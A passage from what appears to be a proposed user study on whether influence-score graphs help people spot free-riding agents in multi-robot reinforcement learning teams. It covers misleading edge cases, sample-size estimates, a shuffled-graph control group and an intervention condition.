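Some teams should include cases where influence scores work badly, such as a leader that always goes to the same place or a hard-working carrier that the team could spare. The researchers should report results for these cases separately. A graph might help people understand ordinary teams but still lead them to accuse the spare carrier of free-riding, and an overall average could hide that mistake.

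If 60 percent of people can find the free-rider from video alone and 75 percent can with both video and the graph, the study would need about 150 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, assuming that each person judges one team. Fewer people would be enough if each judged several teams. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial on finding the causes of a single agent's failures, with 33 people in one group and 37 in the other. Groups of that size would usually miss a difference of 15 percentage points if each person gave only one answer.

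The group with the shuffled graph would show how much harm a wrong graph can do. If its members blame the wrong robot more often than people who see only the video, and are just as confident, they are trusting the graph over what they can see. Another group could get no graph but be allowed to stop any robot and watch how the others respond. If that group does best, developers might help observers more by letting them run their own interventions than by giving them a graph of the results.
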